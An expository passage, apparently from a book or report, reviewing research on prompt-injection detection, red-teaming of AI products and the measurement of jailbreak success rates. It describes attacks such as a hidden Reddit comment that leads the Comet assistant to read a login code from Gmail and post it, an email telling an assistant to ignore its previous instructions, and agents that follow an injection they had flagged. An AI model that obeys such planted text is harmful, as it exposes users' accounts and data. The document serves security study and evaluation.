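Zhang and colleagues built realistic pages from 100,000 anonymised tool results from a browser agent with millions of users, then generated attacks and inserted them. The benchmark has 14,719 pages, about half of them malicious, with 11,039 for training detectors and 3,680 for testing them. It covers 11 types of attack. Some are hidden in parts of the page that users don't see, such as code comments, and others blend into a visible paragraph. The researchers also added harmless "distractors", such as hidden form fields, so that a detector could not succeed by flagging everything hidden.

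Recall is the share of malicious pages that the detector flags. Precision is the share of flagged pages that really are malicious. The F1 score combines the two:

> F1 = 2 × precision × recall ÷ (precision + recall)

It runs from 0 to 1 and is low if either part is low. BrowseSafe is also the name of Perplexity's defence, whose detector is an open model that the researchers trained on the benchmark's own training pages. Its results, beside the best settings of some other models from 2025, were:

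| Detector | F1 | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| PromptGuard-2 (86 million parameters) | 0.360 | 0.983 | 0.221 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard (20 billion parameters) | 0.796 | 0.994 | 0.664 |
| GPT-5 | 0.855 | 0.930 | 0.792 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 0.863 | 0.935 | 0.801 |
| BrowseSafe | 0.904 | 0.978 | 0.841 |

BrowseSafe also answered in under a second, while Sonnet 4.5 took 23 to 36 seconds, far too long for someone waiting on a web page. The comparison slightly favors BrowseSafe because the other models were not trained on these pages. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that most of them would match or beat BrowseSafe with that training.

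A recall of 0.841 means the detector missed about 16% of the malicious pages. The precision of 0.978 would be lower in use, because it depends on half the pages being malicious. BrowseSafe's other scores imply false alarms on about 1.7% of harmless pages. If only one page in 1,000 were malicious, the detector would raise about 20 false alarms for every attack it caught. The researchers set its threshold with a 1% false-alarm rate in mind, and suggest that a product which handles interruptions well could accept 5% or even 10% to catch more attacks.

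The benchmark can also show where detectors perform worst, which the audit's five exploits cannot. Across more than 20 detectors, average balanced accuracy (the mean of the success rates on malicious and harmless pages) was 90.2% on pages without distractors and 81.2% on pages with three. Detectors scored 84.9% on blunt commands and 74.6% on attacks disguised as ordinary text. Attacks in languages other than English were the hardest of the 11 types to detect.

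Zhang and colleagues also retrained their detector with some kinds of example left out. Performance did not drop on unfamiliar websites, but F1 fell to 0.863 on unfamiliar types of attack and to 0.788 when attacks were in parts of the page where the training examples had none. The last figure is the worrying one because an attacker chooses where to put the text. According to eSecurity Planet's *Red-Teaming BrowseSafe Exposes AI Browser Guardrail Gaps*, researchers at the security company Lasso reported a 36% bypass rate against the detector within hours, using standard techniques.

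### Recognising an attack and resisting it

A detection score doesn't measure how an assistant responds to a malicious page that the detector misses. *BrowseSafe++* (Chen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests detection and response separately. Its larger benchmark has 38,675 pairs of pages that are identical except that one page in each pair contains an injection. Most of the injections (32,187) come from live websites.

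Fifteen models judged whether a page contained an attack and then, in a separate run, carried out a user's task on it. In 74% of the cases where a model followed an injection, the same model had flagged the page as an attack in the other test. Claude Sonnet 5 both flagged and followed the injection on about 20% of pages, and GPT-5.5 on about 2%. When Comet's assistant read the correctly spelled threat, it recognised the fraud and declined to act, but these results suggest that recognising an attack doesn't reliably stop a model from following it.

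Perplexity's design avoids some of this difficulty by using a separate detector to check the page. If the detector finds an attack, the system replaces the page with a notice that something was blocked, so the assistant has to resist only the attacks that the detector misses.

Chen and colleagues also measured how much a fixed set of attacks understates the danger. They replayed the original injections against seven models on 1,024 tasks, and the attacks succeeded on 0.49% to 4.00% of tasks, depending on the model. Then they let an AI attacker revise each failed injection based on what had gone wrong, with up to 64 attempts per task. The success rate rose to 31% against Sonnet 5, the most resistant model, and to 95% against Kimi K2, the least resistant. Many of these attacks only changed the agent's answer. When the attack had to alter something, such as a file or a message, success rates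 ranged from 8% to 91%. Stealing a mailbox is probably closer to this kind of attack.

Human testers also revise their attacks, so in that respect an audit with five exploits is closer to a real attack than a benchmark that replays thousands of fixed pages. An audit can also cover new attacks sooner. Two of the exploits from April 2025 relied on fake security checks, and one of those also announced a fake policy change. The first BrowseSafe benchmark had no separate category for either, although its "social engineering" category may include some of these attacks. Chen and colleagues added both in 2026, after seeing them often on live websites.

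Unlike the audit, the benchmarks can, within limits, compare defences and show whether a repair also works against attacks that the audit's testers didn't think of. In the newer benchmark, GPT-6 Astra had the highest F1 of the general-purpose models but still wrongly flagged about 14% to 15% of harmless pages. Two small detectors that the researchers trained on the benchmark's own pages did better. But the live injections in that benchmark came from pages that an existing classifier or a list of text patterns had picked out, and the researchers kept only those that a panel of three AI models mostly agreed on. Attacks subtle enough to escape all of these filters are missing, so detection is probably harder on the open web than in the benchmark.

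None of this gives a failure rate for Comet. Chen and colleagues tested models from several developers in their own sandbox, and the first paper does not report whether its detector catches the pages that Trail of Bits built. The benchmarks aren't independent of the product either. Kyle Polley, Perplexity's security lead, co-wrote both papers and supplied the client's endorsement in the account of the audit. Perplexity released the first benchmark and its detector publicly, so outsiders can rerun them and challenge the results, but nobody outside the engagement can rerun the audit.

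### The contract, the report and the retest

The contract between Perplexity and Trail of Bits is private, so readers don't know how many days the testers had, whether they saw the source code, which features were off limits, or whether Perplexity could edit the public account. The threat model lists the tool that searches browsing history as a path between the zones, but none of the published exploits uses it. The testers may have tried it and failed, run out of time, or found something that Perplexity preferred not to publish.

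A full report would probably answer some of these questions. Trail of Bits publishes the reports that its clients clear for release, but in June 2026 its catalogue listed no audit of Comet from the period. By contrast, the entry for its 2025 audit of WhatsApp's Private Processing feature gives the length of the work, 12 weeks, and links to a report. The most likely explanation for the missing Comet report is that Perplexity has not cleared it. Many clients don't clear theirs, so its absence doesn't mean the report is damning.

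The missing retest matters more. Trail of Bits' account of the audit doesn't mention one, but it quotes Polley as saying that the firm's approach "helped us identify and close these gaps before launch." This may well be true of the exploits as the testers wrote them, but it is more doubtful that Perplexity had closed the general route from a page summary to a user's mailbox.

In July 2025, Chaikin and Sahib found that this route worked. In their demonstration, the attacker controls no website and only posts a Reddit comment with instructions hidden behind a spoiler tag. When a user asks Comet to summarise the discussion, the assistant looks up the user's email address, requests a login code for their Perplexity account, reads the code in Gmail, and posts the address and the code in a reply to the comment. The attacker can then take over the account. In all of Trail of Bits' published exploits,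 the attacker controls the page, so they don't cover an attacker who can only post on someone else's site. The BrowseSafe threat model includes both kinds of attacker.

Perplexity had not hired the two Brave researchers, and Brave, which was building a similar assistant, stood to benefit if Comet looked bad. But they published a dated record of their retests, which the paid audit did not. They reported the weakness on 25 July, and Perplexity made a first fix two days later. On 28 July they found the fix incomplete. The weakness appeared to be gone on 13 August, and they went public on 20 August, about a month after Comet's debut, according to Tom's Hardware. Further testing then showed that Perplexity still hadn't fully stopped this kind of attack, and they reported it again.

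## A corporate red team at work: Microsoft's tests of more than 100 AI products

Trail of Bits tested Comet for an outside client, while Microsoft's AI Red Team works for Microsoft's own product groups. The team's only job is to find risks, and the product groups have the staff and budget to fix them.

*Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) is the Microsoft red team's own account of its work. Microsoft set up the team in 2018 to look for ordinary security flaws and for ways to fool older kinds of machine learning. Between 2021 and October 2024, the team ran over 80 operations on more than 100 generative AI products. Some were bare models, and others were systems built around a model, such as the assistants Microsoft calls copilots. The team focused mostly on security in the early operations, but later it increasingly looked for what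 Microsoft calls responsible AI harms, such as hate speech or encouragement of self-harm.

Even the number of operations is uncertain. *PyRIT* (Lopez Munoz, Minnich and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the same team, reports more than 100, but this may be a count of products, since one operation can cover several.

The testers work for the company responsible for the products, so their results would not count as assurance under the accountants' standard. They do, however, have several years' experience with many different products, which few outside firms could match.

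### Working back from the harm

The team describes every attack or failure with the same threat model, which has five parts. Bullwinkel and colleagues illustrate it with an assistant that summarises a user's emails:

- System: the email assistant, including the model and the software around it.
- Actor: a scammer.
- Techniques: the scammer sends the user an email with hidden text, which tells the assistant to ignore its previous instructions and show a malicious link.
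- Weakness: language models often fail to distinguish their operator's instructions from the text they are processing.
- Impact: if the user clicks, the link might steal data or install malware.

The actor can be an attacker or an ordinary user who runs into a failure by accident, and the testers play both. Bullwinkel and colleagues think harmful content is probably worse when a user gets it without trying, although most safety research assumes that someone is trying to elicit it.

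The testers start planning an operation with impact, the last item in the list. They ask what harm the product could do in the real world, then work out how somebody could cause it. They think this is more likely to produce useful findings than starting with a favourite attack.

The testers identify possible harms by looking at what the system can do and where people will use it. A small model may not be able to decode base64, a way of encoding text as letters and digits, so testing it with instructions hidden in base64 would waste time. A larger model may decode the instructions and follow them. The same model can do much more damage when it summarises patients' records than when it helps someone write short stories.

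Schellman gives its penetration testing clients similar advice. But working back from the harm only helps if the testers can follow every route that matters, including routes through systems that belong to another department or company, like the returns system at the kitchen equipment shop.

### Three cases and their evidence

One of the team's published cases involved a flaw in ordinary software and had almost nothing to do with AI. The product used generative AI to process videos and relied on an old version of FFmpeg, a widely used video program. The testers scanned the services behind the product, then made and uploaded a malicious playlist file. The old software allowed server-side request forgery, in which an attacker makes a company's server send requests for them. A server inside the network can often reach systems that outsiders cannot, so the testers watched the product's responses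 for details of internal resources.

The evidence here is a file and a sequence of steps. The cause is known, and another tester could repeat the attack on the same version with little chance of a different result. The product group updated FFmpeg and moved it to an isolated environment without network access, which should also limit the damage from the next flaw in FFmpeg. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't say how far into the network the testers got, or whether they retested the product.

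In another operation, the testers looked for gender bias in an image generator. They wrote prompts about people at work, such as a secretary talking to a boss, without mentioning anyone's gender. They sent each prompt 50 times and labelled the people in the pictures by hand.

A single picture of a male boss would not prove a skew, because a balanced generator would produce one about half the time. If 40 of the 50 pictures showed a female secretary, the 95% confidence interval for the generator's long-run rate would run from about 67% to 89%. That would be good evidence of a skew for this prompt, but 50 more pictures after a fix might be too few to detect a modest improvement.

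The testers also need a criterion for judging bias. They could compare the pictures with an even split or with the actual workforce, and the same 40 pictures would look more biased by one standard than by the other. Bullwinkel and colleagues print four of the images but don't give the counts or a pass mark, so readers can learn the method from this case but not how biased the generator was.

In the third case, the testers posed as distressed users of a chatbot. One user had lost someone close, another wanted mental health advice, and another spoke of self-harm. The conversations ran for several turns because a chatbot that answers sensibly at first can still respond badly later.

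The evidence is a transcript and somebody's judgement of it. To make those judgements more consistent, the team was writing guidelines with Microsoft researchers and experts in psychology, sociology and medicine. The guidelines describe scenarios, give examples of acceptable and risky behaviour, and sort the possible harms by severity, which Microsoft's published severity classification does not do for content issues.

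The guidelines were unfinished when the paper came out. Bullwinkel and colleagues also don't report how many conversations the testers held or how often the chatbot responded badly. They classify the role-play as "defense evasion", a security term that fits this case awkwardly because a grieving user isn't trying to evade anything.

The three cases would need different retests. For the video product, the testers could upload the same malicious file after the repair and see whether the attack still worked. For the image generator, they would need many new pictures and an agreed criterion for judging them. For the chatbot, they would need new conversations and qualified people to judge them, who might still reasonably disagree about an answer.

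### PyRIT and the Phi-3 models

The team had too many products to test everything by hand, so it built PyRIT, a free toolkit that automates the repetitive parts of an attack. PyRIT takes a prompt from a stored collection and can disguise it, for example by translating it or swapping letters for numbers. It then sends the prompt to the target and records the exchange, and a scorer, often another language model, checks whether the attack worked. In longer attacks, an attacking model reads each reply and writes the next message.

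Lopez Munoz and colleagues demonstrated this on Gandalf, an online game in which players try to trick a chatbot into revealing a password. The game has ten levels of increasing difficulty. PyRIT, with GPT-4o as the attacker, completed the first four levels, and the paper reports no results for the other six.

The published transcripts show that an automated scorer can accept incorrect or incomplete answers. In one transcript, the level 1 password is COCOLOCO, but the chatbot answers COLOLOCO. At level 2 it only lists the letters in the password, POTENTIAL, and at level 3 it leaves an E out of WAVELENGTH. The scorer marked all three as successes, apparently because it checked whether the reply contained a password, not whether the password was correct. These replies are still damaging, because an attacker could easily guess the passwords from them, but a success rate based on this scorer would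 count near misses as full successes.

Bullwinkel and colleagues use models to score replies on simple questions, such as whether a reply contains hate speech. They find these models less reliable at scoring answers about medicine, cyber security and weapons of mass destruction, and bring in experts to judge those.

The team used PyRIT heavily before Microsoft released Phi-3, a family of small open models. In a "break-fix" cycle, the red team attacked the model, the developers trained it further to resist those attacks, and the red team tried again. The testers spent six weeks preparing prompts and testing candidate models across 15 categories of harm. They simulated an unskilled attacker who simply asks for harmful content and a somewhat more skilled one who uses encodings and publicly known jailbreaks.

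Harmful answers fell in every category. Lopez Munoz and colleagues warn that their percentages are inflated, because the red team wrote the prompts to provoke harmful answers. The percentages therefore don't measure how often ordinary conversations go wrong. The fall may also overstate the improvement, since they don't mention testing on prompts that the developers never saw. A model can learn to resist the attacks in its training without becoming as good at resisting new ones.

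### Red teaming and safety benchmarks

Bullwinkel and colleagues argue that red teaming is different from safety benchmarking. A benchmark can measure only harms that someone has already thought of, and a model's new abilities can create harms that no existing test covers. The same answer can also be harmless in one product and dangerous in another.

Their example is an automated telephone scam. The testers told a leading language model that nobody would be harmed, gave it a scam to carry out and described some persuasion tactics. They then connected it to text-to-speech and speech-to-text software so that it could hold a spoken conversation. A benchmark of written answers would not have shown what these parts could do together. The demonstration shows that somebody could build such a system, but it did not measure how many people would fall for it.

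This is a good reason to do both kinds of work, as the team recommends. Red teams can find problems that later benchmarks measure. At Microsoft, other teams run the standard safety benchmarks.

In practice, red teaming and benchmarking overlap. For Phi-3, the red team sent prepared prompts to several models, scored the answers automatically and compared the results with those of rival open models. Lopez Munoz and colleagues call this benchmarking. The image generator test, which ran each prompt 50 times, was also a small measurement. The team seems to move between searching for new failures and measuring known ones, depending on what the product group needs.

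The distinction also doesn't excuse the lack of overall results. Bullwinkel and colleagues don't report failure rates across the products, how many operations found a serious flaw, how many found nothing, or how often product groups fixed the problems reported to them. They also don't explain how the team chose its five published cases. A single failure rate might mislead because different products need different tests, but Microsoft could still count severe findings and completed fixes.

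Microsoft employees wrote the entire paper, and they are assessing their own practice. Much of their advice is plausible, and they admit that old software caused one of the flaws, which is unflattering to the company. But the paper offers expert testimony supported by selected examples, so it can't show that the team's methods work better than others.

### Whether simple attacks are enough

The team's other main claim is that attackers rarely need advanced mathematics. In a gradient-based attack, the attacker uses the model's internal parameters to calculate which small changes to an input will move the output toward what they want. This takes a lot of computing power and usually requires full access to the model, which most commercial products don't provide.

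The testers often did well without it. One vision model usually refused typed requests for help with illegal activities, but often complied when the testers put such requests in an image as text. In another operation, the testers combined several simple steps, writing all the prompts by hand. They used prompts in a less common language to discover a product's internal functions, planted instructions that made the model write a script calling those functions, and ran the script to extract private data.

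Bullwinkel and colleagues support the claim by citing *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients* (Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues, 2022), a position paper by researchers from universities and industry. Apruzzese and colleagues first searched a public database of AI incidents and found no evidence of gradient-based attacks. They then asked a security company for data from its phishing detector, which uses deep learning to spot web pages that imitate well-known brands.

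In July 2022, the detector was uncertain about some 9,000 phishing pages, and human experts had to check them. Apruzzese and colleagues found that most were unlike anything in the detector's training data. They looked more closely at a small subset of the others, and published screenshots of 100 evasive pages. These 100 pages used tricks that took little effort, such as cropping, masking or stretching a logo.

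The sample is less conclusive than the title suggests. It came from pages that made the detector uncertain. If a sophisticated attack made the detector confident that a page was harmless, the page would never have reached the human checkers or the sample. It is also hard to prove from a finished page that nobody computed a gradient to make it. The researchers answer "We cannot prove it (yet)" to their own question about whether real attackers compute gradients.

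A phishing page that gets past a detector must also fool the person who sees it. Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023), in *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, showed 126 people pages that had evaded a commercial detector, without telling them that the study was about phishing. Most people easily recognised the crude pages, but some of the better ones fooled almost everybody. A tester who starts from an attack's impact would prioritise those convincing pages, however they got past the detector.

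A phishing detector from 2022 is also very different from a chatbot. The team's experience with chatbots partly makes up for this, but testers who mostly write prompts by hand will mostly find weaknesses that such prompts can expose. Bullwinkel and colleagues say that basic techniques often work as well as gradient-based ones, and sometimes better. They publish no results comparing the two, although a team inside Microsoft should be able to get full access to at least some of the company's own models.

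The claim is most convincing as a statement about the resources an attack requires. An attacker has no reason to use a demanding method while a simpler one works. Bullwinkel and colleagues make this argument, and note that jailbreaking most models took few resources when they wrote. As simple attacks stop working, attackers may change their methods. One possibility is an AI attacker like the one Perplexity's researchers used against browser agents, which revised its attempts automatically without needing the target's parameters.

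Apruzzese and colleagues argue that academics have often done a poor job of measuring the resources an attack requires. In a 2021 contest, teams tried to get phishing pages past a detector with as few queries as possible. The winners used 320 queries but were the last to submit, while the third-place team used 608 and submitted first. An academic ranking by queries would place the slower team higher, but a security firm selling ten days of testing might prefer the faster one. Of 88 papers on attacking machine learning that appeared at four leading security conferences from 2019 to 2021, only three gave a cost in money, and none counted the attackers' effort.

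### The criticism that red teams look only at models

Majumdar, Pendleton and Gupta (2025) argue in *Red Teaming AI Red Teaming* that AI red teaming has become too narrow. They trace red teaming to Prussian war games of the early nineteenth century and describe its purpose as challenging a plan's assumptions. They say AI companies mostly look for flaws in a finished model and pay too little attention to the people, software and organisation around it.

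Their alternative starts at a project's inception, when a red team would ask whether the problem needs AI at all. The team would then examine the product's design, data, development, deployment and maintenance, and finally its retirement, when old data and users' habits can still cause problems. They call this macro-level red teaming and would combine it with micro-level tests of the model. A third, "meta-level" set of recommendations covers how the two levels inform each other, how organisations report flaws to one another, and what happens when several agents interact.

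Part of the criticism doesn't apply to Microsoft's work. The FFmpeg flaw was outside the model, and the operation that extracted private data depended on how the model and the surrounding software worked together. Majumdar and colleagues cite the Microsoft paper to support their complaint that other tests neglect production systems. Another part of the criticism doesn't apply to the work on distressed users, because those testers were studying how a product affects people rather than how an attacker might break it.

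But the published cases all involve something Microsoft had already built. None describes a red team asking whether a product should exist, or whether a planned design gives a model too much power. The Phi-3 case comes closest to such early involvement, because the testers' findings changed the model before its release. Bullwinkel and colleagues also say little about what happens after a product group receives a finding. Majumdar and colleagues consider that stage essential, and warn that red teaming becomes a performance if nobody tracks the problems, fixes them and checks the fixes.

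They don't report a trial of their own programme, and they concede that methods from cyber security may not transfer to AI. The programme would also be very hard to scope. A client can give testers two weeks to examine a video service, but it can't sensibly ask them to examine every assumption, department and social effect in that time.

A narrower version would be practical. Companies could invite the red team to one meeting while they are still designing the product. At the kitchen equipment shop, such a meeting might have led to the £100 limit being built into the refund tool from the start.

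### Agents in 2025 and 2026

The team's more recent publications include a taxonomy, or organised list, of the ways AI agents can fail. Microsoft's *New whitepaper outlines the taxonomy of failure modes in AI agents* (2025) presents it as a continuation of earlier lists. Microsoft made one of those lists in 2020 with the research organisation MITRE and 11 other organisations. That list grew into ATLAS, the public catalogue of attacks on AI that the red team uses to classify its techniques.

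Microsoft's white paper, *Taxonomy of Failure Mode in Agentic AI Systems*, came out in April 2025. The team worked with colleagues across the company to consider how each kind of agent might fail and with what effects. Some of these agents didn't exist yet, so parts of the taxonomy were predictions.

Microsoft's *Updating the taxonomy of failure modes in agentic AI systems* followed in June 2026, after a year of red teaming. According to a summary on the news aggregator Feedbagel, *Microsoft AI Red Team updates agentic AI failure taxonomy*, the first version covered new failures, such as an attacker taking over an agent, adding a malicious agent to a group, impersonating an agent or changing the order in which agents work, and older problems that agents make worse, such as false information planted in a system's memory. The update added seven failures and practical ways to reduce them. The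 seven include supply chain compromise, in which an attacker tampers with something the agent depends on, and goal hijacking, in which the attacker redirects what the agent is trying to achieve.

The additions suggest that the team learned something from a year of testing that its original analysis had missed, or at least had not listed separately. The edition therefore matters to anyone buying a test of an agent, because a tester who relied on the 2025 list alone could have covered every entry without checking whether an attacker had tampered with the agent's tools.

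## How academic researchers measure resistance to attack

Microsoft's red team described how it broke products but rarely said how often its attacks worked. Academic researchers usually report an attack success rate, because they want to show that one model is safer than another or that a new attack works better than an old one. But if a team tries two jailbreaks on the same model, and one works 65% of the time and the other 40%, the first is not necessarily better.

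Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, use this example to argue that such conclusions often lack support. All six researchers work at Microsoft, and they take their examples of unsupported conclusions from well-cited jailbreaking papers. They object that people who quote figures like 65 and 40 want to know about future attacks, and the figures may be poor evidence about those. They exempt red teaming that only tries to find examples of failure, so their criticism doesn't apply to the five Comet exploits or the malicious playlist file.

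### What the rate is meant to estimate

Chouldechova and colleagues compare the two jailbreaks to two treatments in a medical trial. Suppose that 65% of patients on a new drug survive for three years, compared with 40% on the usual drug. Doctors want to know what will happen to other patients, so researchers use these percentages to estimate the survival rate among all patients of that kind. The rate they are trying to estimate is called the estimand. Competent researchers would not compare two-year survival on one drug with three-year survival on the other, however many patients they enrolled, but mismatches like this are common in jailbreaking research.

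For an attack on an AI system, the estimand is the probability that an attacker achieves a goal. It has no definite value until the researchers settle four things, which the refund agent at the kitchen equipment shop can illustrate:

- Success criterion: what counts as success, such as a refund the shop doesn't owe.
- Population of goals: what attackers want and how often they want it, perhaps many duplicate refunds and a few customers' addresses.
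- Conditions: what the attacker knows and can use, and which version and settings of the agent they face.
- Aggregation: how the results of single attempts combine into a verdict on a goal. Researchers might count a goal as achieved if the first attempt works, or if any of 100 attempts works.

The first three make up what Chouldechova and colleagues call a probabilistic threat model. It is more demanding than the threat models security firms write, because it requires a population of goals as well as a description of the attacker.

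To measure the estimand, researchers use a sample of requests because they can't try every goal. A judge, which may be a person but is often another language model, assesses the answers because the researchers can't ask an expert about every one. The published rate is normally the share of sampled goals that the judge counts as achieved.

Comparing two rates requires comparable estimands, which Chouldechova and colleagues call conceptual coherence. Each rate must also be a valid measurement of its estimand, which depends on the sample and the judge. If the shop tests versions 4.2 and 4.3 of its agent with the same goals, access and number of attempts, and the judge is equally accurate on both, then a difference too large to be chance is good evidence about which version is safer. If version 4.3 faces ten attempts per goal and version 4.2 faces one, a higher rate for 4.3 is very weak evidence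 that it is less safe, and a larger sample would not help because it would only make each rate more precise.

The two conditions are sufficient but not always necessary. If version 4.2 fails on 30% of goals after one attempt and version 4.3 fails on 10% of the same goals after ten attempts, version 4.3 is clearly better, because it failed less often even though attackers had more chances to succeed.

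### One attempt or a hundred

Aggregation can change a rate enormously. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success and the attempts are independent, the chance that all 100 fail is 0.99 multiplied by itself 100 times, or about 37%. The chance of at least one success is therefore:

> 1 − 0.99^100 ≈ 0.63

One paper could report this system at 1% and another at 63%, and both would be right. The same formula gives:

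| Chance per attempt | 10 attempts | 100 attempts | 392 attempts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 1.0% | 9.5% | 32% |
| 1% | 9.6% | 63% | 98% |
| 5% | 40% | 99% | over 99.9% |

The last column comes from a real comparison. Yangsibo Huang, Samyak Gupta and colleagues (2023) tested a jailbreak that varies the settings a model uses to choose its words. They reported an 89% success rate on one version of Llama 2, against 31% for an older, gradient-based attack. Chouldechova and colleagues point out that the older attack got one final answer per request, while the new one got eight answers under each of 49 settings, or 392 in all, and a scoring model picked the most promising. With that many answers, even a request with a 1% chance per answer would succeed about 98% of the time. A fairer test would also have given the older attack 392 chances, using the intermediate versions it produces.

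The formula can mislead when applied to an average, because an average can hide big differences between requests. Suppose one model has a 1% chance of giving a harmful answer to each of 100 requests, while a second model always answers one of those requests and never answers the other 99. Both have a single-attempt rate of 1%, but after 100 attempts per request the first reaches about 63% and the second is still at 1%. A reader therefore can't convert a published single-attempt rate into a repeated-attempt rate without knowing how the successes are spread across requests.

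Chouldechova and colleagues found something similar when they repeated the Llama 2 experiment with a higher temperature, a setting that controls how randomly a model chooses words. The single-attempt success rate stayed near 20% except at the highest temperatures, but the share of requests that succeeded at least once in 49 attempts rose. Many requests had become less likely to work on any one attempt, while others had gone from practically no chance to a small one, which is often enough for at least one success in 49 attempts.

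They also checked whether elaborate jailbreaks do better than simply repeating a request. They sent a small Llama 2 model 160 requests from another study, 50 times each, at a high temperature and with no jailbreak. For 83% of the requests, the judge accepted at least one answer as harmful. The best of the 17 jailbreaks in that other study had scored 88% on the same model with about as many attempts, and most of the others had scored below 60%. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and the 88% aren't strictly comparable. Still, anyone who claims that a new jailbreak works should probably first show that it does better than sending the same request 50 times without one.

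The right number of attempts to measure depends on how many the attacker can make. If the shop locks a customer's account after three suspicious messages, the success rate after three attempts matters most. If customers can keep trying without limit, the single-attempt rate is badly misleading. An attacker who learns from each failure, like the AI attacker in Perplexity's later benchmark, may succeed more often than the formula predicts because later attempts are more likely to work than the first.

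### Harmless requests and unreliable judges

Comparable estimands don't help if the sample of requests is poor. Chu and colleagues wrote the 160 requests for their own study and intended them to violate the usage policies of large AI providers, but some don't. One request in the adult content category asks for tips on using dating apps. Chouldechova and colleagues judge that, of the ten requests about political activities, only one clearly breaks OpenAI's policy, seven are borderline, and two are clearly allowed.

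Chu and colleagues reported success rates above 80% for political requests on two OpenAI models, and took this as a sign that the models did not enforce the company's policy. But the policy may have allowed some of the requests, in which case answering them was not a failure. The results gave reason to suspect this, because 31% to 52% of the 160 requests, depending on the model, counted as successes on the first attempt without a jailbreak.

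The judge can also distort the results. It may miss real successes or count failures as successes, and both errors affect the rate it reports:

> Expected reported rate = (true rate × share of successes the judge catches) + ((1 − true rate) × share of failures it counts as successes)

In one example from the paper, overall accuracy conceals a difference in the judge's errors on two systems. Both systems have a true success rate of 50%, and the judge labels about 80% of the answers from each correctly, but its labels give a success rate of 60% for one and 46% for the other. On the first system, the judge correctly labels 90% of successes but also counts 30% of failures as successes. On the second, it correctly labels 76% of successes and counts 16% of failures as successes.

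False alarms matter even more when attacks seldom work. If the true success rate is 1%, and the judge catches every success but also counts 2% of failures as successes, the measured rate will be about 3%, and two thirds of the reported successes will be mistakes.

The choice of judge can even reverse which of two models appears safer. Chouldechova and colleagues cite results from Andriushchenko and colleagues (2024), who scored the same jailbreak with two judges. Its success rate was 24% on Claude Haiku and 40% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet according to a judge that followed fixed rules, but 64% on Haiku and 36% on Sonnet according to a judge based on ChatGPT.

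Chouldechova and colleagues want researchers to report the judge's accuracy separately for each model and each type of attack, and to correct for its errors where they differ. This takes a lot of work because people have to label a sample of answers from every model. Without these steps, a difference of a few percentage points between two models is weak evidence that one resists attacks better.

### A competition to attack AI agents

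Most of these examples involve chatbots that only produce text. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a much larger test of agents, which the security company Gray Swan ran as a three-week public competition with $40,000 in prizes. The sponsors included the UK's AI Security Institute and several frontier developers. Staff of OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, whose models were among the targets, co-wrote the paper. The work is academic in form, but some of the people who did it had a stake in the results. To reduce bias, the organisers hid the models' names from participants.

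The competition had 41 scenarios. In some, the agent used tools such as email or a shop's ordering system, and in others it wrote code or operated a computer through its screen. Each scenario began with a user giving the agent an ordinary task. The participant controlled one piece of outside text the agent would read, such as an email or part of a web page. The participant succeeded if this text made the agent take a particular harmful action and the agent's final reply gave the user no sign of it. In most scenarios, a program checked the action and a language model judged the reply.

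In the study, 464 people made 271,588 attempts against 13 models. They submitted 67,634 of these for judging, and 8,648 succeeded, which is 3.2% of attempts or 12.8% of submissions. Dziemian and colleagues calculate the success rate per attempt, which seems the better choice because participants could see the agent's response before deciding whether to submit. But this counts unsubmitted attempts as failures, although no judge looked at them.

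Attacks succeeded least often against Claude Opus 4.5, in 0.5% of attempts, and most often against Gemini 2.5 Pro, in 8.5%. The main results cover 37 scenarios and exclude four from an opening round. Participants beat Opus at least once in 13 of the 37 scenarios, or 35%, and beat Gemini at least once in all of them. A company choosing a model for an agent that reads thousands of emails a day would want to know the 35% as well as the 0.5%, and which 13 scenarios were involved.

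The models did not all face the same conditions. Three couldn't process images, so they weren't tested on the scenarios that involved a computer screen. Those scenarios were Gemini's worst, with an attack success rate of 16.2%. Without them, Gemini would still have ranked last, but by a smaller margin. The organisers turned off extended reasoning for most models but not for Gemini and two others. Participants also chose which models and scenarios to attack, although most models had between 130 and 160 attackers.

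For the scenarios that used tools, the researchers report a success rate of 4.82%, with a 95% confidence interval of 4.68% to 4.96%. The interval is so narrow that they appear to have treated every attempt as independent. The attempts clearly weren't independent, because one participant wrote a template that, with small changes, worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. Without that participant, some of the rates might have been noticeably lower.

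Dziemian and colleagues then replayed 2,679 of the successful attacks against all the models. Opus again did best, with 2.5% of the attacks working on it. Gemini 2.5 Pro was no longer the worst, as 45% of the attacks worked on it, compared with 53% on Alibaba's Qwen3 VL. Every attack in this second test had already worked on at least one model, and most had come from the weaker models. At least 44% of the attacks that had worked on Opus also worked on each of the other models, but none of the attacks that had worked on Qwen worked on Opus. A security firm that tests a strong model with attacks collected from weak ones will therefore overestimate its resistance.

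The attack success rate in an earlier competition on the same platform depends on how it is calculated. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (2025), a paper from Gray Swan and the UK institute, covers about 1.8 million attempts against 22 models in 44 scenarios. More than 62,000 attempts, or about 3.4%, succeeded. The paper reports an average of 12.7% because it divides by user sessions instead of attempts. It also reports a rate of 100%, because participants made every model fail at every type of behaviour they targeted. When the researchers replayed a selection of strong attacks, models failed on 20% to 60% of behaviours after one query, and most failed on nearly all of them after ten.

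These rates don't predict how often attacks succeed in ordinary use. In the later competition, participants could read the whole conversation before writing their text and knew exactly which action the agent had to take, while real attackers usually have to guess. Dziemian and colleagues describe their results as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, and did not test attackers who adapt over a longer conversation.

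### Whether benchmarks measure what they claim to

Construct validity is the degree to which a score supports claims about what it is meant to measure. A low attack success rate is meant to indicate resistance to attack, but an incompetent agent can also have one. If an agent often fails to use its refund tool correctly, some attacks will fail for the same reason that legitimate refund requests do.

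*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* (2026) describes two checks that psychologists have used since the 1950s. Tests of the same ability should give similar results, and they should agree less with tests of other abilities. Dziemian and colleagues did something like the second check by comparing attack success with scores on difficult science questions. More capable models were slightly harder to attack, but the relationship could be due to chance (a correlation of −0.31, p = 0.3). This gives no sign that the weaker models looked secure because they were incompetent, but there were too few models to rule that out.

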